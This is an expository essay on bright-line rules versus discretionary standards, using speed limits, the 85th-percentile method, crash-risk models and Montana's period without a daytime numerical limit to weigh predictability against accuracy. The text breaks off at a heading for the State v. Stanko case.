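# Bright-line rules versus discretion in law enforcement

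## Rules, standards, discretion and proxies

A legislature that wants to stop people driving dangerously can forbid driving faster than 65 mph, or it can forbid driving faster than is reasonable. Legal scholars call the first a rule, often a bright-line rule, meaning a legal command whose breach depends on a few facts specified in advance. They call the second a standard, meaning a command stated as an aim or quality, whose content someone decides only when applying it. Lawmakers face this choice in most fields of law. They have drawn bright lines at a driver's blood alcohol level, a pilot's sixtieth birthday and, in recent years, the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence model. The choice is easiest to see in traffic law, because rules and standards often apply on the same road.

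Korobkin (2000) uses the same two speed laws in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* to show the difference. Under the rule, a driver breaks the law at 66 mph but not at 65, whatever the circumstances. Under the standard, a judge or jury has to look into the driving conditions and decide whether the speed was reasonable. A driver doing 64 in freezing fog has obeyed the rule but probably violated the standard.

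The legislature is concerned with danger and uses speed as a proxy, a measurable fact that stands in for that concern. The value of the proxy at which legal consequences begin or change, here 65 mph, is the threshold, or cutoff. Discretion is an official's power to choose between outcomes in a particular case. The law may grant this power openly, as a standard does, or merely fail to prevent it.

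The age limit for airline pilots is a clearer example of a proxy. For decades, US regulations barred anyone from piloting a commercial airliner after turning 60. The law professor Colin Diver analysed this limit in his 1983 paper *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*. He assumed that the regulator's real aim was to retire pilots once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeded the cost of finding and training replacements. He then drafted three versions of the regulation. The first grounds every pilot at 60. The second grounds any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors, and disqualifies pilots with particular combinations.

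Diver compared the drafts on three qualities. Transparency means the words have a settled meaning for the people who must follow them. US courts enforce a minimum of transparency by striking down penal laws too unclear to give fair notice or restrain officials, under the void-for-vagueness doctrine. Accessibility means people can apply the law to a case without much effort. Congruence means the law produces the results its author wanted. The age-60 draft is the most transparent, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying (it is over-inclusive) and may let some fly who should stop (it is under-inclusive). The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be laborious to use.

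Diver warned that the "unreasonable risk" draft looks the most faithful to the aim only if we assume that whoever applies the word "unreasonable" will mean by it what the regulator meant. He also tried adding an exemption for fit pilots in their sixties to the age limit, but ran into the same problem. An exemption for the "reasonably healthy" is vague, while one for pilots who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

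### Between the two ends

Few laws are purely rules or purely standards. Korobkin treats the two as ends of a scale and places a law on it by how well a citizen with good legal advice could predict where the legal boundary lies. Exceptions that nobody can foresee move a law toward the standard end. A speed limit that exempts ambulances on call is more complicated than one that exempts nobody, but it is no closer to a standard, because anyone can still work out in advance how it applies.

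In *Problems with Rules* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein catalogued many devices that fall between strict rules and full discretion, and several of them appear in traffic law. A rule with excuses, for example, sets a fixed limit but lets a violator argue that breaking it was justified. Korobkin's example is a court that occasionally excuses a driver who sped to avoid hitting another car or to get a sick friend to hospital. He still calls the limit a rule, though not a pure one, as long as such acquittals are rare.

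A speed limit has less force when exceeding it only creates a presumption that the driver broke the law. The *Speed Limit Setting Handbook* (Schroeder, Neuner and colleagues, 2025), a federal guide for traffic engineers, notes that state laws differ on this point. In some states, exceeding the limit is always unlawful. In others, the law only presumes that it is, and it is up to the driver to show that the speed was safe in the conditions.

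Lists of factors are further towards the standard end. California's Basic Speed Law forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent. Caltrans, the state's transportation department, summarises the law's factors as weather, visibility, traffic, and the surface and width of the highway. The list gives a court factors to consider but no weights for them, so rain on an empty road remains a matter of judgement. California also has a 65 mph maximum for most circumstances, so a driver who obeys that rule can still violate the standard in the Basic Speed Law.

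Guidelines fit awkwardly on the scale from rules to standards, because a single scale does not capture both how precise a directive is and whether it is binding. Engineers, for example, post an advisory speed below the warning sign for a sharp curve. An advisory 35 mph is as precise as a 35 mph limit, but it is not binding. Exceeding it is not in itself an offence, although Schroeder and colleagues point out that the advisory speed can count in deciding liability after a crash.

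Laws also move along the scale between rules and standards after they are enacted. Korobkin describes a law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. Once a court has held that an apartment without heat is not habitable, and later courts treat that decision as settling the matter, the standard contains a rule about heat. Similarly, a standard requiring reasonable speed would gain a rule if a court held that driving 60 mph in dense fog is always unreasonable.

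Rules can also become standards, and this change matters more for law enforcement. Korobkin argues that it happens when officials enforce a rule rarely or randomly. That description is a little too generous, because a standard names the quality an official is supposed to look for, while an officer who lets nine speeders pass and tickets the tenth may not be looking for anything in particular. But Korobkin is right that the wording of a law does not show how much discretion officials have under it. Finding that out requires following a case from the statute book to the courtroom.

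### The enforcement chain

What happens to a driver doing 74 mph where the limit is 65 depends on a series of decisions, starting with those of the legislators who wrote the law and the road agencies to which they delegate power. Korobkin notes that lawmakers who write a speed rule must think through the cases beforehand, such as 75 mph in dry daylight and the same speed in bad weather, while those who write a standard can leave that work to whoever decides the dispute. A rule therefore requires judgement too, but different people exercise it, and they do so earlier.

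Police commanders then decide where to send patrols, and local officials decide where to put cameras. Speed statutes seldom specify which roads to watch, and on a road that nobody watches, the limit affects only drivers who choose to obey it.

An officer with a radar gun also chooses which cars to measure and how far above the limit a driver can go before being stopped. This margin is called the tolerance. If it is 10 mph, the officer lets the driver at 74 pass, and the driver never learns that the officer measured the car. With a camera, whoever programs the trigger speed sets the tolerance once for every driver who passes.

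Stopping a car is a further decision. When all the traffic is moving at 74, an officer can pull over only one or two vehicles, and the speed limit doesn't determine which. The officer may choose the fastest car, the nearest one, or one whose driver looks a certain way. Enforcing a rule against only some of the people known to break it is called selective enforcement.

After stopping a driver, an officer decides what to charge, and national figures exist for that decision. *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022* (Tapp and Davis, 2024) reports a US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey that asked residents about their most recent contact with police. Drivers in traffic stops were about as likely to receive a warning (about 44%) as a ticket (43%), and 9% experienced no enforcement action. The survey covers stops for every reason, including broken tail lights, so these figures are not specific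 to speeding.

An officer can also write down a lower speed than the radar showed. If many officers do this to keep drivers below the point where the fine rises, recorded speeds cluster just under that point, a pattern economists call bunching.

This freedom can extend to serious violations, even when the rule is as exact as a speed limit. New Jersey's Office of the State Comptroller (OSC) examined stops in which drivers presented courtesy cards or claimed a friend or relative in law enforcement. Some of these drivers had been going faster than 100 mph, and troopers suspected others of drunk driving. The most serious consequence in these stops was that the trooper told the driver about a voicemail left for the officer the driver had named.

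Adjudication is the last stage for drivers who receive a ticket. A prosecutor may drop the charge or accept a plea to a lesser one. A judge may dismiss the case, accept an excuse or choose the size of the fine.

Under a reasonable-speed standard, all these choices would remain, and the officer and the judge would also have to decide whether 74 mph was unreasonable on that road at that hour. A fixed limit removes their discretion over what counts as an offence but leaves most of their discretion over who is penalised for it, so a law written as a rule can still be largely discretionary in practice.

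### How the number gets onto the sign

State legislatures set default speed limits for whole classes of road. Schroeder and colleagues cite examples of 20 mph in residential areas, 25 in business districts, 55 on two-lane undivided highways and 65 on rural interstates. A state can change a default on a chosen date, even though the roads are no safer that day than the day before. Iowa had capped rural highways at 55 mph for years but ended the cap on July 1, 2026, according to Carscoops' *Iowa Spent Years Capping Rural Highways At 55, That Ends July 1* (2026).

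Road agencies can override the default speed limit on a particular stretch by posting a higher or lower one after an engineering study. *Engineering Speed Limits*, from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which issues national guidance on road signs, describes the goal as the maximum reasonable and safe speed for normal conditions. The engineer thus applies the standard's test of what is "reasonable" once, in advance, for everyone who will use the road, instead of leaving a judge to apply it after the fact.

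For decades engineers have mostly based speed limits on how fast drivers already go. They measure the speeds of unobstructed vehicles, find the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed, and post a limit near it. *The Eighty-Five Percent Solution*, a policy brief from the University of California's Institute of Transportation Studies, cites the Federal Highway Administration as saying that most places in North America set limits this way.

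The choice of 85 has a statistical interpretation. If speeds follow a bell curve, about 84% of drivers travel no faster than the average plus one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A draft of California's sign manual from Caltrans equates the 85th percentile with that point and treats it as the upper limit of reasonable speed. If the average is 60 mph and the standard deviation is 6 mph, the 85th percentile is 60 + 1.04 × 6, or about 66 mph, and an engineer who rounds to the nearest 5 posts a limit of 65. If the average is the same but the standard deviation is 8 mph, the 85th percentile rises to about 68 mph and the engineer posts 70. Greater variation in speed thus leads to a higher limit, which is odd because the practice's defenders count such variation among the dangers.

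Taylor and Hwang (2020), in *Eighty-five percent solution*, set out the usual defence of setting speed limits at the 85th percentile of drivers' speeds. Such a limit seems reasonable to the typical prudent driver, narrows the differences in speed between vehicles and lets police concentrate on outliers. Sundquist (2020), in *85th percentile rule was supposed to be a starting point*, recounts that Taylor and Hwang traced the practice to the 1930s and 1940s, when its advocates wanted to defer to drivers' collective judgement and worried about "creating too many lawbreakers". Most observers instead trace it to safety research and a 1964 report.

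This history does not refute the safety case, because a practice that began for one reason may still serve another. The evidence on crashes is more damaging. Jalopnik's *Where The '85th Percentile Rule' For Speed Limits Falls Short* reports that in 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, found no strong evidence that the 85th-percentile speed is the one with the fewest crashes. The method is also partly circular. The Institute of Transportation Engineers' *Setting Speed Limits* explains that wide lanes and long sight lines prompt people to drive faster, so the measured speed partly reflects what an earlier engineer built. And before any rounding, the method puts 15% of the measured drivers over the limit when the sign goes up, unless they slow down.

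Federal guidance now gives the 85th percentile a smaller part. It appears in the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, whose 11th edition FHWA published in December 2023. A revision dated December 2025 is current, but in the passage on speed limits it only corrected a misspelling of "percentile" and updated a book title, as FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* records. The manual separates what agencies "shall" do from what they "should" do. Outside the statutory defaults, they shall base a limit on an engineering study that considers the road's context, and they shall post it in multiples of 5 mph. The study should consider six kinds of evidence:

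- the roadway environment, including driveways, parking, transit, and people walking and cycling
- the road's physical characteristics, such as lane width, grade and sight distance
- the geographic context, from urban district to open country
- at least 12 months of reported crashes
- the distribution of speeds, including the median and the 85th percentile
- trends in past speed studies

On urban and suburban arterials, and on rural highways that double as a town's main street, engineers should not use the 85th percentile without considering all the other factors. On freeways, expressways and other rural highways, they should still set the limit within 5 mph of the 85th percentile, provided that they have found nothing in the other factors to justify a different number and have considered, as far as practicable, other ways of slowing traffic. Where drivers go well above the posted limit and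 the setting does not support a higher one, FHWA asks engineers to consider changing the road or the enforcement.

Not all states share this caution. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Guidelines for Selecting Speed Limits* still directs engineers to use the 85th-percentile speed, even on roads with a lower inferred design speed.

FHWA lets the engineer conducting each speed study decide which factors prevail. Like California's Basic Speed Law, this approach lists factors without weighting them, but an engineer applies them instead of a judge. The speed limit that a trooper enforces with radar therefore began as an engineer's application of a standard, and a different engineer with the same data might have posted a different limit, such as 60 mph.

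Anyone who knows how the speed limit was set at 65 knows that danger doesn't begin at 66. A legislature could drop the number and forbid unreasonable speed, as Montana did for daytime drivers in the late 1990s, but legislatures almost everywhere keep it. Why do they keep a cutoff that everyone knows is inexact?

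## What a cutoff gets wrong at the margin

How inexact the cutoff is depends on how danger changes with speed, and road safety researchers have spent decades estimating that curve.

Their usual tool is the power model, which the Swedish researcher G. Nilsson proposed in 1981 and set out again in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (2004). It relates the number of fatal crashes on a road to the average speed of the traffic there, before and after some change such as a new limit:

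fatal crashes after = fatal crashes before × (average speed after ÷ average speed before)⁴

Nilsson used physical reasoning to set the exponents at 4 for fatal crashes, 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, and 2 for all injury crashes. If average speed rises from 65 to 66 mph, the formula gives (66 ÷ 65)⁴ ≈ 1.06, or about 6% more fatal crashes. A rise from 65 to 75 mph gives about 1.77, or 77% more.

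Researchers have re-estimated the exponent several times since. *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009) pooled 526 estimates from 115 studies and produced separate exponents for urban and rural roads. *Using Speed-Crash Models Appropriately* (Frith and Tate, 2024), a guide for engineers, lists a best estimate of 4.1 for fatal crashes on rural roads and freeways, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 5.3. Across that interval, the 10 mph increase would increase fatal crashes by 51% to 113%.

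The most recent re-estimate is higher. In *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) used only studies with at least some data from after 2000 and found exponents of 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. Deaths should rise a little faster with speed than fatal crashes do, because speed also affects how many people die in each crash. But the 5.5 comes from only 18 estimates, whose plain weighted average is 4.4. It also applies to roads where traffic started at 95 km/h (59 mph) or less. Data from faster roads implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths, which Elvik and colleagues considered implausible. An exponent of 4 is therefore a cautious round number for fatal crashes on a 65 mph road.

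The table sets the figures at 65 mph to 100 and shows how they change under each exponent.

| Average speed (mph) | Fatal crashes, exponent 4 | Deaths, exponent 5.5 | A driver at that speed, limit 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 73 | 64 | lawful |
| 65 | 100 | 100 | lawful |
| 66 | 106 | 109 | unlawful |
| 70 | 135 | 150 | unlawful |
| 75 | 177 | 220 | unlawful |
| 80 | 229 | 313 | unlawful |

Liability begins between 100 and 106 in the second column. The much larger rise from 60 to 65 has no legal consequence, and neither does the rise from 70 to 75 if the fine is flat. Elvik and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve, in which every extra km/h multiplies deaths by about 1.08. It matched the data about as well as the power model. The two curves differ in steepness at high speeds, but neither has a step at 65 or any other speed.

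### From the road to the driver

The power model describes average speeds on a road, not one driver's risk. A 6% rise in fatal crashes when all traffic speeds up by 1 mph doesn't mean that a driver who goes 1 mph faster than yesterday is 6% more likely to kill someone.

Studies of individual drivers are harder to do. In the best-known ones, Craig Kloeden and his colleagues in South Australia used crash reconstruction to estimate how fast cars had been going before crashes that sent someone to hospital, and compared those speeds with the speeds of cars that had not crashed. Frith and Tate report that on rural roads, a car going 10 km/h faster than average had twice the risk, and one going 20 km/h faster had nearly six times the risk.

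The road safety researcher Ezra Hauer objected that these studies did not control for what kind of driver speeds, and that their risk calculation could inflate the result. Elvik and colleagues accepted both points. When they reanalysed the Australian counts more simply, they found a curve of the same shape as the one for average speeds, perhaps slightly flatter. A Swedish comparison suggests that Kloeden's curve is too steep for predicting what happens when a limit changes. For a cut from 110 to 100 km/h, it implied 27% fewer crashes with deaths or serious injuries, while the power model implied 9%. Frith and Tate note that actual crash studies have come closer to the power model. So a driver's own risk very probably climbs smoothly with speed too, but how fast it climbs is uncertain.

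Even a perfect curve relating an individual driver's speed to danger would give only the average danger at each speed. Two cars doing 40 mph can pose very different dangers, depending on who is nearby and what the driver is doing. Frith and Tate cite the highest impact speeds at which people can be expected to escape death or serious injury: 20 to 30 km/h for a pedestrian hit by a car, 50 km/h when one car strikes another from the side, and 70 km/h in a head-on collision between cars of equal mass. Rain, darkness, worn tyres and a driver's tiredness also affect the danger, but a radar gun doesn't measure them.

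The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) classified 28% of fatal crashes in 2024 as speeding-related. NHTSA's *Speeding* (2026) counts crashes in which a driver exceeded the limit, but also those in which an officer judged that a driver was going too fast for conditions. Some drivers in the second group may have been under the limit, so the 28% does not measure how much harm comes from breaking speed limits.

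### When an official would do better

If cars at the same speed differ so much in danger, an official who looks at each case might judge danger more accurately than one who applies a cutoff, depending on the official's skill. A small model with hypothetical numbers makes the comparison explicit.

Let *h* be the true danger of a drive, scored on some scale, and *s* its speed. For someone who knows only the speed, the best estimate of a drive's danger is the average danger of all drives at that speed. The rule's error is the average squared gap between each drive's danger and that estimate, which is the variance of danger among drives at the same speed, written Var(*h*|*s*). Suppose it equals 4, so that a typical drive is about 2 points away from the average for its speed.

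An official who considers the weather, the traffic and the driver will make a different kind of error. The official's estimates may be too high or too low on average, and the size of that average error is the bias, *b*. They may also vary because the official was tired or missed something, or because a different official would have judged the case differently. The standard deviation of that variation is the noise, σ (sigma). The average squared error is then *b*² + σ².

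With σ = 1.5 and no bias, the official's error is 1.5² = 2.25, below the rule's 4. If the official also has a bias of 1.5, the error rises to 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5, and the rule does better. The break-even bias is about 1.3, and it is lower for a noisier official. At σ = 2, even an unbiased official only ties with the rule.

The comparison depends heavily on the road. On a fenced motorway in dry weather, speed may account for most of the differences in danger, so Var(*h*|*s*) is small and an official's judgment would add little. On a shopping street, the variance is probably large.

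The model favours the rule by assuming that whoever set the limit knew the average danger at each speed. A legislature that misjudged it would add its own squared bias to the 4. The model also counts every error, but a court or an officer only decides whether to penalise, so an error does harm only when it changes that decision. An official who overrates the danger of a very careful driver by 2 points still lets that driver go. A single figure for bias can also hide unequal treatment. An officer who is harsh with one group of drivers and equally lenient with another has an average bias of zero, though the first group always fares worse. Economists have measured differences of this kind among highway patrol officers.

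Nobody has measured *h* directly. Diver suggested measuring it indirectly for his pilot regulations by giving people hypothetical cases, asking them to apply the wording, and seeing how often their answers matched the ones the rulemaker wanted. He conceded that this would be an expensive proxy.

### The safe speeder's complaint

Suppose an officer tickets someone for driving at 74 mph in a 65 zone. It is a dry morning on an empty interstate, the car is sound and the driver is alert. The driver might argue as follows:

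1. The speed limit exists to prevent danger.
2. I was not dangerous.
3. A penalty is justified only if it serves the law's purpose in the case at hand.
4. So this penalty is unjustified.

People who make this complaint usually leave the third premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The first premise is close enough to the truth. Speed limits have other uses, such as making speeds more uniform, but those mostly serve safety too.

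The second premise is ambiguous. Arriving safely is weak evidence for it, since almost all dangerous drives end without a crash. If "not dangerous" means no more dangerous than the same driver at 65, the premise is probably false on any of the curves above. The driver has a better argument in claiming to have posed less danger at 74 on this road this morning than many drivers whom the law allows to do 65 in heavy rain or thick traffic. That will often be true, and it must be true of some drivers whenever cars at the same speed differ much in danger, so the complaint deserves an answer that accepts it.

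The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer would object to the third premise. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation. Lawmakers start with a justification, such as keeping irresponsible people from driving, and adopt a generalisation that roughly fits it, such as a minimum age of sixteen. If officials set the generalisation aside whenever it does not serve the justification, it is only a rule of thumb. On Schauer's account, it is a rule only if they treat it as a reason in itself, even in cases where it fits badly. His example is an officer with the power to ticket everyone who exceeds 55 mph and nobody else. Unlike an officer told to "ensure safe driving", she may determine how fast a car was going, but not what speed is unlawful or who deserves to be let off.

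If officers accepted the third premise, they would treat the posted speed limit as a rule of thumb and enforce a ban on dangerous driving instead. That may or may not be a good idea, but it can't be logically necessary for every rule to give way to its justification whenever the two conflict.

The driver could fairly ask what is gained by following a generalisation when the officer can see the facts. Legislators may need a general rule, but the officer has already stopped the car, can see that the road is empty, and could let this driver go.

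Schauer answers by comparing error rates. A procedure expected to produce six mistakes in a thousand cases is better than one expected to produce ten, even though someone looking at one of the six alone could see it was a mistake. The figures are invented, but the reasoning is the same as in the comparison of 4 with 4.5. An officer allowed to excuse safe speeders will also excuse some unsafe ones. Drivers can't pick out only the correct exceptions either, because someone who overrates his own skill will make the safe speeder's complaint in the same words and with the same confidence.

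This argument doesn't establish whether the rule or the official makes more mistakes, as Schauer acknowledges. The answer depends on the officials and the setting, and it has to be measured. Schauer denies that rules are always better, and he has some sympathy for the view that people overestimate how often officials err.

Schauer's second argument is about who should decide, and it doesn't depend on counting mistakes. Suppose a police officer concludes, perhaps correctly, that secretly recording a dangerous suspect without the required court order would do more good than harm. Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer act on that conclusion, because changing the rule is somebody else's job. Likewise, the safe speeder has taken over a decision that the legislature and its engineers were supposed to make. I doubt this matters much at 74 mph on an empty road, where it makes little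 difference who decides, but it would matter more if every driver did the same.

Letting a safe speeder go is also a larger assertion of power than it seems. Schauer observes that narrowing a rule to spare someone seems more modest than stretching it to catch someone. For example, a restaurant that admits a guide dog despite a "no dogs" sign seems to assume less authority than one that uses the sign to exclude bears. Traffic law in places like California already provides for the second kind of correction, since a driver doing 64 in fog can violate the Basic Speed Law. No similar provision protects the safe driver at 74, who depends on the officer's leniency.

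### The gap

Replying to Schauer in *The Gap*, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander (1991) concedes more to the driver. He argues that what lawmakers have reason to command and what an individual has reason to do can always conflict, even after the individual accounts for the value of having rules and the damage that breaking one might do. The driver may therefore have been right to do 74, the legislature right to forbid it without exception, and the court right to impose the fine.

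Alexander gives two reasons for the gap. Lawmakers make mistakes, but somebody's decision has to be final. People who follow rules also make mistakes, so they often do better with a blunt rule that is easy to follow and monitor than by applying its purpose directly. Alexander argues that lawmakers who are just as fallible can still write good rules, because they may know more or be deciding in better conditions. For example, an engineer with a year of crash reports is in a better position to choose a speed than a driver who is late for work.

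Writing the exception into the law does not close the gap. If drivers could disobey a speed limit whenever the reasons for obeying it were outweighed, each of them would have to decide everything afresh. Schauer prefers to give rules presumptive weight, so that people may break them only for especially strong reasons. But some drivers will have reasons good enough to justify speeding yet not strong enough to overcome the presumption, so the gap remains for them.

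The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people with limited time for deliberation can rationally act on an earlier intention without reconsidering it. On this view, a driver who resolves to obey speed limits, and does so out of habit, acts rationally even on an empty interstate. Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, replies that this works only while the driver doesn't reflect. Once she notices the empty road and concludes that driving at 74 would be better than keeping to the limit of 65, Bratman's own theory no longer supports obeying the limit. Sherwin also doubts that it is always permissible to avoid the problem by ignoring what is in front of one. She recalls W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who stifled his doubts about an old ship and sent it to sea, where it sank.

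Other ways of coping with the gap seem to involve concealment. Alexander and Sherwin (1994) argue in *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* that rules work best when people slightly misunderstand them. Drivers who believe that danger begins at the posted limit will obey it more reliably than drivers who know how an engineer chose the number. A state could also announce a strict limit and secretly tell its officers to spare some violators, at least until drivers find out. Or it could make punishment more automatic, so that nobody has to ticket a blameless driver in person. Alexander mentions this last approach because people find it hard to punish someone who did the right thing, even when they accept the reasons for the punishment.

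Ticketing a safe speeder may help keep drivers with worse judgement from making exceptions for themselves, so his complaint doesn't prove that the ticket serves no purpose. But he is right to feel that he is paying for a benefit that goes mostly to other people, and the larger the fine, the stronger the case for fixing the rule.

### Repairing the rule

Over-inclusion comes mainly from a lack of detail, and replacing a speed limit of 65 with a "reasonable speed" standard doesn't guarantee more detail. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) separates how finely the law distinguishes between cases from the choice between a rule and a standard, which affects only when the law gets its content. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, points out that tax codes draw far more distinctions than a jury would if simply asked what tax was appropriate.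 A busy traffic court applying a reasonable-speed law, by contrast, may consider little more than the speed and the weather.

A crude standard may still have one advantage. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, in *On the Virtues of Simple Standards*, argue that people's beliefs about a vague law can vary in useful ways even when courts do little to distinguish between circumstances. Drivers might slow down in fog because they assume a court would care about fog, even if it wouldn't. When a speed limit is posted, drivers know what the law is, so legislators who want them to slow down in fog have to write that into the rule.

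The most direct fix is to write the missing factors into the rule. Suppose the speed limit depended on weather and traffic as well as on the road, and that these accounted for half of the differences in danger that speed doesn't explain. In the illustration above, the rule's error would fall from 4 to 2, lower than even the unbiased official's 2.25.

Adding distinctions to a rule makes more work, because somebody has to devise them, drivers have to learn them, and courts have to apply them. Kaplow stresses that detail improves behaviour only if people find it worth learning. His example is a set of complicated rules about which routes hazardous cargo may take. Most motorists will never read them, and that does no harm, because the hauliers who regularly carry such cargo will. A complicated speed limit would work less well, since it would apply to everyone and drivers would need to know the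 limit while driving.

Some distinctions are also cheap for the driver and expensive for the state. A driver knows whether she slept last night, but a court would struggle to find out. Kaplow warns that in such cases courts may spend money on the distinction again and again while few people change their behaviour. (His wider comparison of what rules and standards cost belongs with the question of proof.)

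Variable speed limits adapt to conditions without giving drivers more to learn. An electronic sign can show 65 on a clear morning and 50 in a storm, and the driver still has only one number to read. The road agency has to pay for signs and sensors, and it needs a record of what each sign displayed at the time of an alleged offence. A person or a program also has to set the limit, and if a sign still shows 50 after the storm has passed, harmless drivers will be caught speeding. A variable limit also applies equally to an alert driver and a half-asleep one who pass the same sign at the same time.

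Graduated fines reduce the jump in liability at the limit, but they don't address the differences between drivers. Kaplow explains that if more harmful acts carry higher penalties and less harmful ones lower penalties, the law deters the worst conduct more without overdeterring the rest. For example, a fine could grow in proportion to the extra danger above 65 mph, using the curve with exponent 4. If the fine were $200 at 75 mph, it would be about $16 at 66 mph and $335 at 80. A driver who drifts 1 mph over the limit, or whose speed the radar misreads by 1 mph, would lose very little.

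But it may cost more than $16 to stop a car and process the ticket, so police would probably let such cases go. Legislatures that set fines in bands rather than along a smooth curve also create a new cutoff at the edge of each band and encourage bunching just below it. And a safe driver at 75 would still pay as much as a reckless driver at the same speed.

A necessity defence may help a driver with a good excuse. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm, provided that this harm is greater than the one the law seeks to prevent and that legislators have not dealt with the situation or ruled the defence out. Korobkin's driver with the sick friend might qualify. The safe speeder would not, because he avoided only a longer journey. The defence leaves most of the over-inclusion in place because speeding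 must do enough good to outweigh its danger, even when that danger is small.

The defence is also difficult to offer without encouraging people who don't deserve it. Schauer considers acquitting everyone whose violation turned out for the best and punishing everyone else very severely, so that people would break a rule only when they were nearly certain that doing so was for the best. Alexander likens this to the Model Penal Code's defence and doubts that it would work. Some people would still break the rule without justification and escape punishment because they had convinced both themselves and an official that they were justified. Others would make an honest mistake and be punished severely. For example, a driver whose passenger has chest pain has to choose a speed before anyone knows whether it is a heart attack or indigestion.

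## Predictability, and Montana's years without a number

A driver has to choose a speed before any official judges it. Some argue from this that bright lines are worth their inaccuracy because they make the law predictable.

People can obey a law only if they can find out beforehand what it requires. A driver who learns in court that 60 mph was too fast for the fog may slow down in the next fog, but the fine came too late to change how fast they drove the first time.

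A numerical limit is also easier to find out than the content of a standard. *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) explains that a person facing a rule can look it up in the legislative code, or have a lawyer do so, while a person facing a standard has to study past cases and predict what a court would do. The article acknowledges that some people will do neither. The difference is greater in traffic law than in most other areas of law, because hardly any motorists read appeal court decisions and the highway department posts the limit on signs.

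Even a numerical speed limit leaves some uncertainty. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that when the limit is exactly 60 mph, radar guns still err, officers can misread them, and a speedometer may be badly calibrated. But a driver can allow for those errors by staying a few miles per hour under the limit. A driver who doesn't know whether the next trooper will object to 75 or 90 needs a much wider margin.

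Finally, a number that everyone knows helps drivers coordinate. The best speed for merging or overtaking depends on how fast the other cars are going, and a posted limit of 65 gives every driver the same starting guess. If the limit were only a "reasonable" speed, each driver would have to guess what the others think is reasonable. The number doesn't have to be the correct one for this purpose, just as it doesn't matter whether a country drives on the left or the right as long as everyone agrees.

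The comparison with driving on the right is too favorable to speed limits, though, because plenty of people gain by going a little faster than everyone else, while nobody gains by driving on the wrong side. *Bunching on the Autobahn?* (Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel, 2017) examined about 290,000 speed readings from single-lane German roads with a limit of 100 km/h (62 mph) and found no unusual concentration of cars at the limit. Those drivers were not settling on the number, although a limit may still pull the whole range of speeds toward it without creating a peak.

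These claims are hard to test where every road has a limit. Montana went without one for daytime drivers for about three years.

### Montana from 1995

In 1974 Congress began threatening to withhold federal highway money from states that allowed speeds above 55 mph. Montana, which until then had no numerical daytime speed limit, adopted the 55 mph limit but set the fine at $5. *Doing Without Speed Limits* (1999), Robert King and Cass Sunstein's account of this history, describes how widely drivers ignored the limit. Congress repealed the national limit in late 1995, and from that December Montana's daytime law required only a "reasonable and prudent" speed. Numerical limits still applied at night.

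Drivers' average speed rose from 72 mph to 74 and then to 78. *Bill would see how drivers on a rural highway behave without speed limits* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports Arizona legislator Nick Kupper's theory that drivers on rural highways might instead slow down and avoid collisions if the state removed the limits. His bill would test this for two years on part of Interstate 8 between Casa Grande and Yuma, according to *Bill would remove speed limits on stretch of Arizona highway* (Fischer, 2026). Montana's averages are weak evidence against the theory, because speeds might have risen anyway once Congress stopped pressing for a 55 mph limit.

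Officers wrote 4,197 tickets under the reasonable-speed law in 1995, 6,825 in 1996 and 5,262 in 1997. The law dated from 1955, so in 1995 officers could already use it alongside the numerical limit. Once the numerical daytime limit was gone, officers who objected to a driver's daytime speed had to write the ticket under the 1955 law, so the 63% rise in 1996 doesn't mean that 63% more people drove badly.

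Road deaths in Montana went from 215 in 1995 to 198 in 1996 and 265 in 1997. King and Sunstein warn that the deaths support no clear lesson. Driving without a number could look safer or disastrous depending on which year someone picked. Even if nothing about the roads changes, totals of around 215 typically differ by about 20 from one year to the next by chance alone. The fall of 17 in 1996 is within that range. The rise of 67 in 1997 is well outside it, but weather, the amount of driving and a few crashes with many victims can also move the total in a state with so few people.

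Nilsson's power model doesn't settle the matter either. With an exponent of 4, a rise in average speed from 72 to 74 mph implies about 12% more fatal crashes, and a rise from 72 to 78 mph implies about 38% more. Deaths in Montana fell by 8% and then rose to 23% above the 1995 figure. The second year fits the model loosely, and the first doesn't fit at all. Comparing daytime with night-time deaths would be more informative than statewide totals, because Montana dropped the numeric limit only in daylight. Arizona's bill would allow a similar comparison, since the rest of Interstate 8 would keep its limits.

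The $5 fine complicates every before-and-after comparison. The average driver was already doing 72 under the old limit, so in 1995 the state replaced a rule that few people took seriously with a standard that its patrol enforced. The change therefore doesn't show what happens when a state replaces a working rule with a standard.

The evidence on predictability itself is better. King and Sunstein found that officers and judges named conflicting speeds when they said where "reasonable and prudent" ended. A driver could satisfy one trooper and get a ticket from the next one down the road for the same speed in the same weather. Disputes also took more work. King and Sunstein report 614 extra hours of case preparation and court time, which is not a great deal for a whole state. If all of it fell in 1996, it came to between five and six minutes for each ticket, though most of the hours presumably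 went into the few that drivers contested. (How much trials cost under each kind of law is a separate argument for rules.)

One of the drivers who contested a ticket was Rudy Stanko, and his case ended the experiment.

### State v. Stanko

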